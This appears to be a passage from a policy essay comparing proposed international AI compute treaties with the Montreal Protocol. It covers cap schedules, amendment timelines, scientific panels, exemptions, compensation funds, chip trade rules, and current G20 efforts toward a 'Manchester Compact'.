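The parties to an AI treaty would do better to adopt a schedule, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did when they set percentage cuts years in advance. The cap could fall by two thirds each year unless the parties voted to change the rate. They would then need later adjustments only to correct errors in the forecast behind the schedule.

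Such a schedule couldn't last long. A cap that falls threefold a year from 10²⁴ reaches 10²² in just over four years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a training run of that size in about a week. Below that level, inspectors would have to watch small businesses and eventually home computers. This is why their draft also restricts research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive measure than anything in the ozone treaty.

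Suppose that in April 2031 the panel finds a different danger. Companies are taking models they trained legally and running thousands of copies together for weeks, and these groups can do things no single copy could. A lower cap on training would not affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar gap because it concentrates on training. They acknowledge that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. The definition of frontier methods in Article II of a web version of the draft also leaves out techniques that do not change a trained model, such as prompting.

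A limit on running models is a new subject, so the parties need an amendment, which they could adopt in November 2031 at the earliest. The five ozone amendments took 19 to 27 months to come into force after adoption. On that schedule, this one would take effect between mid-2033 and early 2034, and it would bind only the states that ratified it. If a state with many data centres stayed out, companies could run their models there. The parties could require ratification by states with two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity before the amendment took effect, much as the original Protocol did with consumption, but this would give the largest states another way to delay it.

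| | Lower cap, ozone rules | Limit on running models, ozone rules | Either change, Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The parties, by consensus or a double majority | The parties, then each state separately | The United States and China |
| Time from proposal | About 14 months | At least 26 to 34 months | None, once both agree |
| Who may stay out | Nobody, except by withdrawing | Any state that doesn't ratify | Nobody, except by withdrawing and giving up its larger chip clusters |

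The amendment dates are optimistic, because they assume the parties agree at their first meeting. The HFC amendment took seven years from the first formal proposal to adoption. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, but in the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months.

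The negotiators could avoid the second delay if the original treaty listed the compute used to run models, with a duty to report it but no limit. The ozone parties did something similar with HCFCs in 1990, although they still needed another amendment to set a limit. If the AI treaty allowed an adjustment to set the first limit, the parties could respond to the 2031 finding in about fourteen months. But states would then be accepting a limit before anyone had discussed its size, and many legislatures would object.

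### Experts who advise but don't decide

The ozone treaty's panels report on what is happening and what is feasible, and governments choose the limits. The AI treaty drafts combine these jobs. The safety institutes in the conditional treaty would judge the risk, set the threshold and trigger a pause. Scher and colleagues' technical body would test models, propose rules and help to enforce them. A government that disliked a decision would then have a reason to attack the evidence too. Separate panels that only assessed the evidence would make this less likely.

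The UN has already created a scientific panel on AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the General Assembly resolution that set the terms for the panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. No treaty sets limits for the panel to review, so its findings don't require governments to vote on anything. An AI treaty could have the panel review its limits and require governments to vote in response. It could also add a second panel of engineers, modelled on TEAP.

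Recruiting the engineers would be difficult. Companies helped the ozone panels because they expected to have to give up CFCs anyway, whereas AI developers expect to keep building larger models. Much of the best evidence also concerns unreleased models, and an engineer who described one candidly could reveal commercial or even military secrets. If the ozone record is a guide, a binding cap would have to come first, because companies would then want the panel to know which safer methods work.

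### Exemptions, money and trade

Scher and colleagues' draft would allow the technical body to exempt from the cap activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft sets no end date for these exemptions. An AI treaty could instead copy the ozone parties' practice of approving a stated amount for a particular use and year. For example, a hospital group might apply to train one medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029, and would have to show that no smaller model would be adequate.

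But users soon release or use up the methyl bromide that an exemption allows, whereas an exemption for training produces a model that anyone with a copy can run for years after the exemption expires. The permit would therefore have to cover the model's later use too, for instance by requiring the model to stay in a supervised data centre and requiring a new application each year to run it.

A fund could cover costs that a country faces only because of the treaty, such as moving chips to supervised sites and training inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that Executive Council members pay for the coalition's budget, and they suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to encourage countries to join. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and sharing AI's benefits the most promising incentives. A fund with an agreed list of eligible costs would let poorer states rely on such promises.

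A compensation fund would do much less for the states that matter most, those with the leading AI developers. Accountants can price the new equipment a factory needs to give up CFCs, but a company that gives up training a larger model mainly loses profit that nobody can estimate with confidence. All the ozone fund's grants add up to less than half of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in one quarter of 2026. No plausible fund could compensate the leading developers, so their governments would have to want the cap for other reasons.

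The drafts already contain stronger trade rules than the ozone treaty does. Scher and colleagues propose denying advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement. Under a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

Two of the ozone rules could still improve these drafts. The first exempts outsiders that keep to the limits, as Taiwan did with CFCs. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement, based on how Taiwan treats the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Under the second, a party counts as an outsider only for the amendments it rejects. An AI version could deny such a party the chips best suited to running large models without expelling it from the whole treaty.

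Trade restrictions on chips work only against states that need to import them. A country that makes its own would lose less, and customs officers can't stop someone from sending a copied model over the internet.

### Should limits loosen as easily as they tighten?

The Montreal Protocol requires the same notice and votes to relax a limit as to tighten one. There are three reasons for an AI treaty to set different requirements for each.

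Some mistakes under an AI treaty would be permanent, whereas extra emissions of a gas eventually leave the air. If the parties wrongly raised a cap for a year, a developer could train a dangerous model in that time, and restoring the cap would not remove copies of the model. A cap that is too strict also does harm, for instance by delaying a medicine, but the parties can raise it later.

Lobbying is a second concern. Finke expects companies with a stake in advanced AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger has passed. Finke also points out that someone could try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe, so the treaty's drafters can't ignore either kind of pressure.

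Third, a fixed cap becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years, when Scher and colleagues' first review conference would meet, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow training that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Requiring consensus prevents a vote to relax the limits, which they present as a protection against pressure to do so, but it also lets either government block the cuts needed to keep the cap equally strict. The thirty-day emergency rule also favors looser limits, because a lowered cap returns to its old level if the two governments disagree. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on efficiency research would reduce the problem only as far as governments could enforce it.

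A good argument against making limits hard to reverse is that governments may be less willing to adopt them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new alarm is false. If the parties could reverse a mistaken cut within a year, supporting it would risk an average of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 years of needless restriction. If reversal needed consensus and usually took ten years, the average would be three years. The government might well vote against the cut, or never join the treaty.

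Aarne and Petrie describe one design in which chips would start with very strict rules, perhaps after a major accident, and later updates could only add permissions. Owners would never have to fear that an update would take permissions away. But the parties could not tighten the rules if they later discovered a danger, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that more efficient methods could eventually make even small computations dangerous.

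A reasonable compromise would require the same majority to raise the cap as to lower it, but make raising it slower and subject to a higher standard of proof. A technical body could lower the cap at once, but only until the parties could meet and confirm or cancel the cut by the ordinary vote. To raise the cap above its earlier level, the parties would also need a year's notice and a finding by the panel that a stated safety condition had been met. If they deadlocked, the scheduled yearly fall would continue. The ozone record offers little evidence on whether governments would accept this, because the only round that mainly loosened limits, in 2018, made a very small change.

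### Could a treaty built on one theory of risk widen?

Scher and colleagues based their draft on the theory that larger training runs and better methods will lead to a superintelligence nobody can control. They think a halt would also reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and misuse, and that people might support it for those reasons. But if serious harm came from small, cheap models, the parties could enforce the cap perfectly and still fail to prevent it.

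The Kigali Amendment shows that a treaty can move beyond its original purpose. It helped that HFCs came from an industry the parties already regulated and that the treaty itself had encouraged their use.

A limit on running models would have similar advantages. It would apply to the same chips, data centres and companies as a limit on training. A training cap would also encourage developers to get more out of existing models by running them for longer, much as the CFC ban encouraged the use of HFCs. The parties could measure the new limit in its own unit, such as chip-hours, without converting it into training compute.

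Job losses and propaganda are more like nitrous oxide from farms. They result from how millions of people use AI, other ministries deal with them, and chip inspectors would have no special knowledge of them. A treaty that tried to cover them would probably achieve little, and governments that feared such an expansion might refuse to join.

The treaty's stated purpose would also matter. Russia could argue that HFCs were outside the ozone treaty's mandate because the preamble was about ozone. Scher and colleagues' draft bans superintelligence "by any means" and defines it by its ability to destroy humanity instead of by its size, so the parties could extend their technical rules to new ways of building it, much as the chemical weapons parties add to their lists. But the ban would not cover a model that could help someone start an epidemic yet could not itself destroy humanity. A purpose such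 as preventing mass casualties from AI would cover both dangers without giving the treaty authority over every social effect of AI.

Cihon and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a single institution can keep expanding its scope. They argue that international bodies tend to keep their original structure, and that an ineffective one that survives can block something better. They mention the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its rules in the 1990s. But they also use HFCs to show a drawback of separate institutions, since no central authority had the power to resolve the conflict between ozone and climate policy.

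One alternative is a framework convention, a general treaty to which governments add specific protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest listing the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. A state could then accept limits on training without accepting rules on, say, military AI. This approach could delay limits, as happened with the Vienna Convention, which had none for its first two years. Governments could reduce this risk by adopting the framework on the same day as a first protocol that caps compute.

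### What governments are discussing

Governments are discussing principles more than limits. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI*, 2026). The government is giving this priority over a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China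 to join.

The Compact, as reported so far, resembles the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol, because it sets no numerical limit that new evidence could show to be too high. The G20 could still prepare for one by naming a year for talks on AI limits, as the Vienna conference did for CFCs, and asking for a review of the reported incidents before the talks. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, so another body would have to collect the reports after Britain's presidency ends.
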